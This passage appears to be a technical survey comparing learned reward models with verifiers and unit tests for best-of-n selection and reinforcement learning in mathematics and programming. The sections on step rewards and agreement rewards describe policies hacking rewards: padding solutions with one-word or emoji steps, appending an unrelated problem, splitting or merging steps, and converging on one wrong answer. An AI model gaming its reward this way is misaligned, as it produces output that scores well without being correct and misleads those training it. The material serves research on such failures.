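The largest set of curves comes from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They took 10,000 answers from various language models to each of many problems from MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K, MiniF2F (formal proofs) and CodeContests (programming), and scored the answers with six leading reward models. The chance that a sample of n answers contained at least one correct answer rose quickly with n. The accuracy of the answer the reward model picked often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell, so the gap to perfect selection often widened.

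### Why some curves fall and others rise

Best-of-n succeeds on a problem only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano and colleagues show that different features of the scores control the two ends of the curve.

Going from one sample to two raises accuracy if the reward model scores the right answer above the wrong one in more than half of all right-wrong pairs. With many samples, only the highest scores matter. If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, the group with the wider spread eventually produces the highest score, even if its average is lower. Accuracy on a problem therefore first rises and then falls if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. In the reverse case, accuracy first falls and then rises.

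The highest right and wrong scores draw level at about

n* = exp( (m_right − m_wrong)² / (2 · (s_wrong − s_right)²) )

where m is the mean score of each group and s its standard deviation. Suppose right answers average 1 point more than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers | n* |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 1.3 | 260 |
| 1.2 | 270,000 |
| 1.1 | 5 × 10²¹ |

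A small change in spread can therefore determine whether anyone sees the decline. The formula is approximate, and it marks the point where wrong answers catch up with correct ones, so accuracy may peak well before that point.

In the real data, right answers had the higher average score, and wrong answers often had the larger spread. This combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as n grows. The model in *Tail Competition* may also explain why benchmark curves often flatten. As n grows, the model's accuracy on nearly every problem approaches either 100% or 0%. The benchmark average then approaches the share of problems on which accuracy is heading to 100%, and it can look stable while some problems improve and others get worse.

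If the peak is predictable, a system can stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the average true reward has at most one peak, and finds it using a set of answers with known true scores. Yano and colleagues do without known answers by fitting two normal distributions to the reward scores and treating the higher one as the correct answers. With the reward model that showed the most declines, stopping early raised accuracy on problems where it would otherwise have fallen, and used far fewer samples. Stopping early did not improve accuracy on problems where it kept rising.

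### Accurate on pairs, poor at selection

Researchers usually test a reward model by how often it scores the better of two answers higher. This test mostly shows how a best-of-n curve begins. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared such tests with real accuracy for 14 reward models, nine trained on comparisons and five process reward models.

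Researchers drew up to 1,024 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH500, which gives a maximum KL divergence of 5.93. The best-of-n formula from the scaling laws fitted the accuracy of the selected answers well. This fit doesn't prove that accuracy fell, because the formula always has a peak, but the peak lies within the tested range only if α/(2β) is below about 2.4.

Kim and colleagues summarize each reward model with a number γ, the area between its score curve and the accuracy curve, divided by the area under the accuracy curve. A value of 0 means the two curves coincide. A high value can mean that accuracy fell, or that it stayed flat while the reward model's score rose.

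The table shows five of the reward models, each used with a 7-billion-parameter policy specialized in mathematics. The pair test is the mathematics part of RewardBench, a popular benchmark. Gaokao is a set of 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams. All figures except γ are percentages.

| Reward model | Pair test | γ | Best-of-64, MATH500 | Best-of-64, Gaokao | PPO, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
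| Skywork-o1 PRM | 79.9 | 0.42 | 56.2 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM | 66.4 | 0.46 | 52.8 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9 | 0.60 | 46.0 | 20.8 | 29.4 |
| ArmoRM | 98.7 | 0.78 | 37.8 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| OASST-Pythia | 95.1 | 0.99 | 26.2 | 8.2 | 26.0 |

The first two are process reward models, and the others were trained on comparisons. The models with the best pair scores were poor at selecting answers, and the two process reward models were much better at it than their pair scores suggest.

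The pair test is misleading because its right answers are short solutions written by people and its wrong answers are longer ones written by GPT-4, so a reward model can pass by preferring short answers. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions in step-by-step form, OASST-Pythia's score fell from 95.1% to 20.2%. A test that compared three right and three wrong answers from a variety of language models predicted γ far better.

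The PPO column gives accuracy at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether accuracy had peaked earlier. PPO accuracy also varies much less than the best-of-64 results, ranging from 26.0% to 30.2% across the ten reward models tried with PPO on this policy.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tracks correctness throughout reinforcement learning on MBPP, a set of simple programming problems. Language-model judges supplied the rewards, and unit tests measured the true success rate. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward kept rising, but true success peaked early and then declined. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, true success ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached with error-free rewards. There was only one run per judge, and neither judge was a reward model trained on comparisons.

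### Selecting with a verifier instead

A verifier that never errs picks a right answer whenever the sample contains one. If each answer is right with probability p, its accuracy is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sample has a p = 5% chance of being correct, 100 samples include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time, and the failure rate falls exponentially as samples are added. Yano and colleagues find that even when a reward model's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of samples n grows, its failure rate may fall only as an inverse power of n. If the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of n, for instance, cutting it from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as many samples.

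Most verifiers do err, since unit tests can miss bugs. Suppose a system samples until an answer passes and returns that one. If the verifier passes a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, the chance that the returned answer is right is

p·T / (p·T + (1 − p)·F)

On any given problem, accuracy can't exceed the share of verifier-approved answers that are correct, however many samples the system draws. This ceiling is much lower on harder problems. If a verifier passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 98% on a problem that the policy solves half the time and 34% on one that it solves 1% of the time.

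As more samples are drawn, accuracy rises toward this ceiling without falling. A new sample affects the result only if every earlier one was rejected, so it can add a right answer but never replace one. Selection with a reward model instead compares each new answer with the highest-scoring one so far, and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The share of wrong answers among those returned can still grow. Suppose half the problems are the easy kind just described and half are the hard kind. With one sample per problem, the system solves 25.5% of the problems, and 5.5% of the answers it returns are wrong. With unlimited samples, it solves 65.8%, but 34.2% of the returned answers are wrong, because nearly all the additional wrong answers come from hard problems.

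In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematics solutions that a verifier had accepted and found a higher share of wrong ones on problems that had needed more samples. Language models given the same task underestimated the verifier's error rate.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, selected programs using the original unit tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and judged them with a much larger set of tests. When there was no penalty for a wrong program, more samples never hurt. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of samples was often below 10. For weak models it could be zero, because returning nothing was better than risking a faulty program. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests, so some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited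 samples.

Running an unreliable verifier several times and taking the majority verdict can lower the ceiling. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the policy is right 40% of the time and the verifier passes 90% of right answers. Of the wrong answers, 40% have a 5% chance of passing a single check, and the other 60% have a 75% chance. A single check therefore passes 47% of wrong answers, and the ceiling is 56%. With many repeated checks, the majority verdict rejects almost all of the first group but passes almost all of the second, so 60% of wrong answers pass and the ceiling falls to 50%.

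## Reward models and answer checking in mathematics

Best-of-n tests how well a reward model selects from answers a policy already gives. Training is a harder test because the policy changes its answers to increase the reward. Several groups have compared the accuracy of two policies trained from the same language model on mathematics problems, one with a learned reward and the other with a verifier.

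The rule-based verifier beat a preference-trained reward model by a few points on problems with simple answers. That lead disappeared or reversed on problems with complicated answers, which such verifiers often misjudge. The most successful learned reward models beat both, but they were trained on correctness labels, so their success is weak evidence about training on preference comparisons.

### Three reward models and two verifiers

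Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-1.7B comes closest to changing only the reward. All runs used GRPO with eight answers per problem, the same small KL penalty and at most 1,000 training steps. On the easily checked problems, training with the rule-based verifier beat training with the reward model by 2.3 points.

The verifier was the program Math-Verify, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters and topped a public leaderboard. Nearly all of Skywork's gain over the starting model came from one of the five competitions, HMMT 2024, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. On the other four, training with Skywork raised the average only from 38.2% to 38.3%, while training with the verifier raised it to 42.9%. Including the unusual HMMT 2024 result therefore halved the measured gap between the two training methods.

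The other 3,000 problems have answers that Math-Verify can't reliably check. One problem is to find all real polynomials p that satisfy p(x² + 1) = p(x)² + 1, and its reference answer is a nested formula. Aggarwal and colleagues tried more rewards on these problems. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer more directly. The researchers trained the policies in the direct mode and tested them in both. The table gives average accuracy on the same five competitions.

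| Reward | Uses the answer key | Long reasoning | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 35.20 | 10.33 |
| Athene-RM, 8B | No | 29.75 | 5.62 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | No | 35.96 | 17.37 |
| AceMath-RM, 7B | No | 36.12 | 13.92 |
| Math-Verify, rules | Yes | 35.67 | 12.25 |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | Yes | 37.67 | 13.58 |
| Reasoning judge, 32B | No | 43.41 | 31.30 |
| Reasoning judge, 32B | Yes | 43.24 | 28.29 |

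The near tie between Skywork and Math-Verify appeared only with long reasoning. In the direct mode, Skywork led by 5 points. It also led, 13.5% to 11.8%, when Aggarwal and colleagues trained a different model, OctoThinker-8B, which started at 10.3%.

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice between Skywork and Math-Verify. Training with Athene lowered accuracy in both modes. On the larger Qwen3-8B, Athene lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 55.0%, and AceMath lowered it to 55.9%. Aggarwal and colleagues class Skywork, Athene and AceMath as RLHF reward models, which they define as learning from human preference pairs, but they don't describe how each model's pairs were labelled. AceMath specializes in mathematics, so many of its pairs may have been labelled by which answer was correct.

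Math-Verify compares a final answer with the reference by fixed rules and often fails when the answer is an equation or a matrix, which makes Skywork's results on the hard-to-check problems look less impressive. In a separate experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers that all had the reference answers. Before training, the model scored 13.31% on a broader set of tests.

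| Verifier | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on equations, matrices and similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, rules | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large language model | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The verifiers differed by less than 2 points on numerical answers but by 22 on complicated ones, where one of them left the policy worse than it began. The 22-point difference is far larger than any gap between Skywork and Math-Verify. A ground-truth-trained policy can therefore do badly because its verifier fails to recognize correct answers, a problem that also affects the final scoring.

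Training can also use a reference answer without a verifier. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, reward a model's reasoning according to the probability the model then assigns to the reference answer. This worked as well as a verifier on mathematics with checkable answers.

### Judges that reason before they score

The reasoning judge in the first table beat every other reward model and every verifier by a wide margin. It is a language model that writes an analysis of an answer and then scores it 1 or 0. The other reward models score answers directly.

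Aggarwal and colleagues built the judge from Qwen3-32B. They drew 16 answers to each problem from the policy they planned to train, and GPT-OSS-120B marked each answer right or wrong against the reference. They then trained the judge on a balanced set of 18,774 marked answers, giving it a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the mark. The judge learned from these labels on single answers, not from comparisons between answers. Because the labels depended on the reference answers, those answers influenced even the version of the judge that had no access to them when scoring the policy.

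Other judges help to separate the possible reasons for its success. These had no special training and did not see the key:

| Judge | Accuracy of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.29 |

A judge seems to need both written reasoning and some skill at mathematics to outperform a reward model. The Llama judge wrote out its analysis but did no better than Skywork. Size alone can't explain the judges' lead, because Qwen3-1.7B beat reward models with four to five times as many parameters while judging a copy of itself. Training on right–wrong labels added about 1.5 points to the result from Qwen3-32B.

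That last gain depended on whose answers the judge was trained on. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the judge on answers from a weaker Llama model or from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the resulting policies scored 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly below the 41.9% reached with the untrained judge. Both judges had become more accurate on the kind of answers they were trained on, but they had too little training on the kind they had to grade during policy training, just as the chess programs had seen too few positions with a queen missing.

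The judge's accuracy also did not predict the policy's accuracy well. The trained judge was about 10 percentage points more accurate when given the reference answer, but the two corresponding policies finished within 0.2 points of each other when reasoning at length. The judge led Math-Verify, the rule-based verifier, by 1 to 2 points on easily checked problems and by nearly 8 on hard-to-check ones. Much of its advantage therefore came from recognizing correct answers that the rules missed.

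### Scoring the steps or the final answer

When every sampled answer is wrong and the verifier scores them all zero, a process reward model can still give the highest score to the attempt whose first error comes latest.

To compare the two rewards, Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for one pass through the MATH training problems, generating eight answers to each. One run used only the verifier's reward, with the standard GRPO formula. Another used only a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with a rank-based formula. A third combined the two signals by ranking answers by correctness first. They averaged accuracy over 32 answers per test problem.

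| Test | Start | Verifier | Process rewards | Correctness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.2 | 83.4 | 80.7 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 53.4 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 70.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 18.6 | 16.1 | 22.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.9 | 32.6 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 40.8 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Average | 28.0 | 37.4 | 37.1 | 42.1 |

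The verifier led on four tests and the process reward model on three. On average, process rewards produced 97% of the verifier's improvement. The verifier led more clearly outside mathematics, by 57.7% to 54.7% on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials.

Process reward models learn from labels that mark each step right or wrong, not from comparisons, although Pronesti and colleagues describe process rewards as a preference signal. The near tie therefore shows that a learned reward can replace an answer key with little loss in performance when it has learned about correctness, but not that people's preferences could do the same.

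### Turning scores into ranks

The process-reward run used an existing method called GOPO, which keeps the order of the scores in a group and discards their sizes. In a group of G answers, the answer with rank ρ receives the advantage

A = 2 − (ρ − 1) · 4 / (G − 1)

The best answer gets +2, the worst gets −2 and the rest are evenly spaced between them. In Pronesti and colleagues' correctness-first version, answers that tie on both rewards get the average of their ranks.

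The earlier example of four answers to one problem shows how the two rankings differ:

| Answer | Learned score | Ranked by learned score | Correctness first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, full working | 1.2 | +2 | +2 |
| Right, terse | 0.4 | −0.67 | +0.67 |
| Wrong, polished | 0.9 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, garbled | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |

Ranking protects training from extreme values. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, the usual formula gives it an advantage of nearly 4, while ranking never gives more than 2. In the experiments, the typical update was slightly larger with correctness-first ranking than with the verifier alone, but updates varied much less. However, ranking treats a trivial difference in score like a large one, so it loses information about magnitude, just as a comparison does.

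Combining the signals in other ways helped much less. Pronesti and colleagues tried weighted sums of the verifier's result and the process score, and a method that standardizes each reward before adding them:

| Combination | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sum, 20% weight on the verifier | 36.0 |
| Sum, 50% weight on the verifier | 37.5 |
| Sum, 80% weight on the verifier | 39.5 |
| Each reward standardized, then added | 37.6 |
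| Correctness first, then process score | 42.1 |

They conclude that the benefit comes from giving the verifier strict priority, but their own weighted sums cast some doubt on this. If process scores lie between 0 and 1, any weight above 50% on the verifier places every right answer above every wrong one. The sum with an 80% weight therefore also gave the verifier strict priority, yet it finished 2.6 points behind. The even spacing of ranks may explain this gap, or it may be chance, since each figure comes from a single run.

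Strict priority also makes the verifier's mistakes more harmful. A right answer that the verifier rejects ranks below every answer it accepts, however high its score from the process reward model. With a weighted sum, a high process score can partly offset that error.

### A reward model that never saw the answers

The trained reasoning judge and correctness-first ranking both depended on an answer key. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, did without one. They built their reward model in three stages:

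1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer. The majority verdict on each step became its label.
3. The 14-billion-parameter model learned from about 63,000 of these checks to explain and judge every step, then give a verdict on the whole solution.

The training data consisted of step labels, with no comparisons. The researchers' hand labels for 788 steps matched the majority labels 89% of the time and labels from a single check 76% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority labels scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. One trained on labels from a checker that had seen the correct answer scored 63.2. Seeing the answer made that checker tend to approve faulty steps when the solution's final answer was right and reject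 sound ones when it was wrong.

Rahman and colleagues then used their reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had first learned to imitate a larger model's solutions. They used GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem and a reward of 1 for each solution the reward model approved. The policy scored 41.13% across MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, compared with 38% when trained by checking final answers. Across six benchmarks, the scores were 47.4% and 43.9% respectively, up from a starting score of 34.5%.

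Having no answer key was not an advantage in itself. Two other reward models learned from the same majority labels but gave their verdicts without explanations. Over the first three benchmarks, they led to only 34.0% and 33.5%, well below answer checking. (Over all six benchmarks, taking the policy's most likely answer to each problem, the better of the two tied with answer checking.)

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer feedback in written explanations. But the policy receives only the final verdict in these runs, so the explanations can help only by changing which solutions the reward model approves. The ProcessBench results show no sign of that benefit, since the reward model that judged steps without explaining them scored higher, 67.5 against 65.7.

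The run using the winning reward model also differed from the answer-checking run in more than its reward. The reward model was trained on judgments from a 32-billion-parameter model, information that the answer-checking run never received. It could also reject solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, while answer checking gave them full marks.

Rahman and colleagues tried an even simpler reward that needed no answer key. They rewarded solutions that agreed with the most common answer among the 16 samples. This matched answer checking at first, but performance collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Rewarding the policy's confidence in its own answers led to a similar collapse.

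Majority voting produced good step labels because the votes came from a separate model and were final before the policy began to train. The agreement reward was useless because it used the policy's own answers as votes, so the policy could raise its reward by making those answers all the same.

### Earning points for steps

Step-by-step rewards give a policy more feedback to learn from, but also more ways to exploit the reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) described this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, when researchers still knew little about using such rewards in training. (This is Jiaxuan Gao, not the Leo Gao of the overoptimization scaling laws.) They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, always rewarding correct answers and sometimes adding a learned reward, so their results show what a learned reward adds to a verifier.

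| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 |
| Right answers only | 30.58 |
| Right answers + outcome reward model | 30.57 |
| Right answers + process reward model | 11.16 |
| Right answers + process reward model, with both repairs | 31.44 |

The outcome reward model, trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, added nothing because it could only estimate what the verifier already supplied exactly. The process reward model was trained on automatic step labels, which counted a step as right if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the correct answer. With this reward, accuracy fell below half its starting level after one pass through the training problems.

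The reward added up the process reward model's scores for every step, so the policy could earn more points by writing more steps. In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5 points and each step up to 1, so six highly rated empty steps could earn more than a correct answer. The policy learned to write long strings of short steps, some of them just one word or an emoji. One such solution earned 146 points.

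Gao and colleagues made two repairs. The first subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so that a bad step can lose points but no step can gain any. The second gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

reward for step k = score(k) − score(k + 1)

When the policy adds up these differences, the intermediate scores cancel and only the first step's score remains, so extra steps add nothing. With both repairs, the process reward model finally did better than rewarding right answers alone, but only by 0.9 points.

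According to Pronesti and colleagues, the field moved from learned rewards to verifiers partly because of this kind of exploitation, often called reward hacking, and partly because correctness in mathematics is usually clear.

Having the reward model explain its verdicts did not remove the problem. Rahman and colleagues found three further exploits:

- **Adding a second problem.** When the format of solutions was unrestricted, the policy attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model judged the appended problem and approved. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 steps, and accuracy fell almost to zero.
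- **Splitting steps.** When 40% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the policy broke simple arithmetic into many tiny steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39.
- **Merging steps.** Under a formula that divided step rewards by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step.

They stopped the first exploit by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. Their most accurate policy scored 44.0% over the first three benchmarks. Its training used step verdicts more cautiously, without discouraging correct steps in failed solutions or encouraging wrong steps in successful ones. Even this method produced overlong solutions unless the researchers penalized extra steps.

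### Length, variety and repeated attempts

Solutions also grew longer when the policy had no direct way to earn points for extra steps. When Pronesti and colleagues extended training on summed rewards, the average solution grew from 410 to 981 tokens (words or parts of words) while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. With correctness-first ranking, the process score rose less, from 0.64 to 0.77, solutions grew from 395 to 740 tokens, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. Putting correctness first prevented most of the accuracy loss, but the policy still raised its process score without becoming more accurate. Pronesti and colleagues did not extend a run on process rewards alone, where accuracy might have fallen more steeply.

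In the runs of normal length, the process-reward policy moved further from the starting model than the verifier-trained policy did (KL divergence of 0.024 versus 0.018). Its output also stayed more varied. Final entropy, which measures how unpredictable each next token is, was 0.30 for process rewards, 0.27 for correctness-first ranking and 0.22 for the verifier. Variety matters when a user can sample several answers, because near-identical answers tend to be wrong together.

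Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, measures this more directly. Rahman and colleagues published it for each of their six benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from those figures.

| Policy | Average accuracy of one answer | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.6 | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| Answer checking | 41.4 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Step verdicts, no explanations | 40.3 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
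| Step verdicts with explanations | 45.2 | 57.5 | 61.9 |

Both kinds of reward raised pass@16 by 8 to 12 points, so neither policy gained single-answer accuracy by losing the ability to solve problems it could once solve with several attempts. The best reward model's lead over answer checking narrowed from 3.7 points with one answer to 2.5 with 16, so part of its advantage was greater consistency on problems that both policies could solve. The pattern might differ at larger k, since a policy whose answers have become less varied can score well with 16 attempts but fall behind with hundreds.

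Gao and colleagues found another sign that reinforcement learning makes answers more consistent. They trained six models on right answers and the repaired process rewards, and in all six, accuracy on MATH rose more for randomly sampled answers than for the most likely answer. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 58.2% for sampled answers and from 57.5% to 60.5% for the most likely one. Training with the repaired process rewards also gave a higher pass@16 than training on right answers alone.

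All of these measurements of variety come from policies whose learned rewards were based on step labels. Aggarwal and colleagues did train policies on preference-trained reward models, but they reported average accuracy, not pass@k. These mathematics experiments therefore don't test whether learning from human comparisons narrows a policy's range of solutions more than learning from a verifier does.

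## Reward models and unit tests in programming

A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output. In reinforcement learning for code, a program usually gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test for its problem and 0 otherwise. A reward model instead scores the program's text without running it.

Many reward models for code learn from pairs of programs ranked by tests rather than people. Training a policy on such a model shows how much learning a reward hurts performance when no rater's mistakes or tastes are involved. The rankings don't record how much better one program is than the other, but this should also matter little, since the pairs mostly contrast a working program with a faulty one. In direct comparisons, these policies scored from about 4 points below to about 4 points above policies trained on test results. Policies trained on a general-purpose reward model scored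 4 to 8 points below those trained on test results.

### Early comparisons

An early result favoured the reward model. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had tests for all their programming problems, but some problems had so few that a faulty program could pass. They trained a reward model on the test results, expecting it to be more robust than the results themselves. On two sets of problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, training with the reward model clearly beat training on the raw results, and they used it in all their later experiments. The problem sets were in-house, so other researchers can't easily check this finding.

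Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, ran a more detailed comparison. GPT-4o-mini rewrote existing programming questions and proposed about 20 tests for each. A stronger model then wrote a solution to each question, and the researchers deleted every test that this solution failed. They kept 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each. If a solution was wrong, this filter would remove good tests and keep bad ones.

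For the reward model, they sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The preferred program in each pair passed more than 80% of the tests, and the other program's pass rate was more than 40 percentage points lower. They left out programs that failed every test, because many of these had only a small syntax error or a missing software package. This gave them about 300,000 pairs.

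They then trained each of three models twice on the hardest quarter of the questions, once with the reward model and once with a reward for passing all tests. The scores are averages over nine benchmark results, some of which overlap.

| Starting model | Start | Reward model | Tests | Tests' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 0.6 |
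| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 3.2 |

The two rewards performed almost equally on the first two models, which had already learned to follow instructions. On the base model, which had not, the reward model produced about 60% of the improvement that tests did. About three-quarters of this gap came from the harder benchmarks. On HumanEval, which asks for short functions, the reward model raised the score from 61.6% to 83.5%, and tests raised it to 84.1%. On one version of BigCodeBench, which asks for programs that use many software libraries, the reward model lowered the score from 45.8% to 41.9%, while tests raised it to 48.6%.

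Zeng and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited flaws in the reward model. The choice of training pairs may have contributed. An instruction-trained model wrote all the programs in the pairs, and the researchers left out completely broken ones. The base model probably wrote different programs, including some that were completely broken.

The same reward model was much more useful for choosing among sampled answers. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, best-of-16 selection scored 47.7%, compared with 40.9% for the model's single most likely answer. Selection with three leading general-purpose reward models scored between 37.3% and 42.5%.

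### A reward model that beat its own tests

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 250 steps on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 contest problems with carefully checked tests, using test results as the reward. They built 52,574 pairs from the programs the model wrote after step 100, each with one program that passed every test and one that failed at least one. They added pairs in which the rejected program was written for a different problem, then used all the pairs to further train a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the general-purpose reward model from the mathematics experiments.

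They also guarded against broken code. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a program that can't even run might outscore one that can. Code with invalid syntax therefore received a reward of 0, and all other code received

reward = ln(1 + e^z)

where z is the reward model's score. This formula always gives a positive number.

The researchers then trained two new policies from scratch with each reward on the DeepCoder problems. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

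| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| *ACECODER*'s reward model | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| *CodeScaler*'s reward model | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Skywork did poorly mainly because of what it had learned to reward. Adding the same protection against broken code raises its 8-billion-parameter result only from 29.3% to 32.0%, while further training on test-labelled pairs adds another 6.6 points.

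Zhu and colleagues argue that the reward model beat the tests, even though those tests labelled its pairs, because its graded scores give the policy more to learn from than a pass or a fail. But the reward model had also learned from Skywork's earlier training and from a whole previous run on the same problems, while the test-trained policy had neither. The result therefore doesn't show that learning a reward is better than using the tests directly when both start with the same information.

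The quality of the tests behind the reward model also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers built a second reward model in the same way from KodCode, a set of synthetic problems with automatically generated tests. They used both reward models to train Qwen3-8B-Base on a third problem set, rStarCoder, whose tests were also automatically generated.

| Reward on rStarCoder | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
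|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Reward model from KodCode | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| Reward model from DeepCoder | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

Only the reward model built from carefully checked tests outperformed the tests on all three benchmarks. The one built from weaker tests did worse than the tests on two. A learned reward can therefore extend the benefit of good tests to problems with poor ones.

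It can also be used on problems that have no tests. When the researchers added 20,000 new problems of this kind to the DeepCoder set, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average rose from 38.6% to 39.6%. With Skywork on this larger set, the policy's answers became extremely long and its reward fell rapidly, so the researchers reported its best score before the collapse.

### How a learned reward can make up for missing tests

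Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but it starts with 0 as the largest number so far. It gives the right answer for every list that contains a positive number and the wrong one for a list of only negative numbers. If no test includes such a list, the program gets full reward, and so does any later program in which the policy repeats the mistake.

Good tests are hard to write automatically. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, trained a model to write a test that exposes the bug in a given program. It succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 16% for the best earlier specialized model. If five such tests were independent, about 10% of buggy programs would still pass all five with the newer model, and about 41% with the older one. Real tests for the same problem tend to overlap, so more buggy programs would pass.

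A reward model may give a low score to a faulty program that passes its tests, because similar mistakes failed tests on other problems. It learns from thousands of problems, so scattered labeling errors partly cancel out. This advantage disappears if the tests keep missing the same kind of mistake, since the reward model then learns to score such programs highly. Some policies also learn to exploit weak tests, which makes both the tests and any reward model trained on their results less reliable.

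As in mathematics, graded scores can also help when every program in a group fails. They can still give the more promising attempts higher rewards, whereas an all-or-nothing reward gives the policy no training signal.

### Partial credit without a reward model

Tests alone can provide graded scores if the reward is the share of tests a program passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this pass-rate reward with the all-or-nothing reward, keeping everything else the same. Training ran for 768 steps, with 16 programs per problem and no KL penalty. RLOO is an optimizer similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

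| Model and optimizer | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model clearly learned faster at first with the pass-rate reward, but the all-or-nothing reward caught up. By the end, accuracy on a single attempt was about equal or lower with the pass-rate reward, and pass@16 was about 2 points lower in all four comparisons. For 97% of the training problems, either both GRPO runs on the DeepSeek model could solve the problem or neither could, so the pass-rate reward had not made a new set of problems solvable. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither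 did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after 256 steps.

The pass-rate reward produced more varied scores. Among groups whose programs did not all score the same, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. But a program's pass rate is a poor guide to how close it is to being correct.

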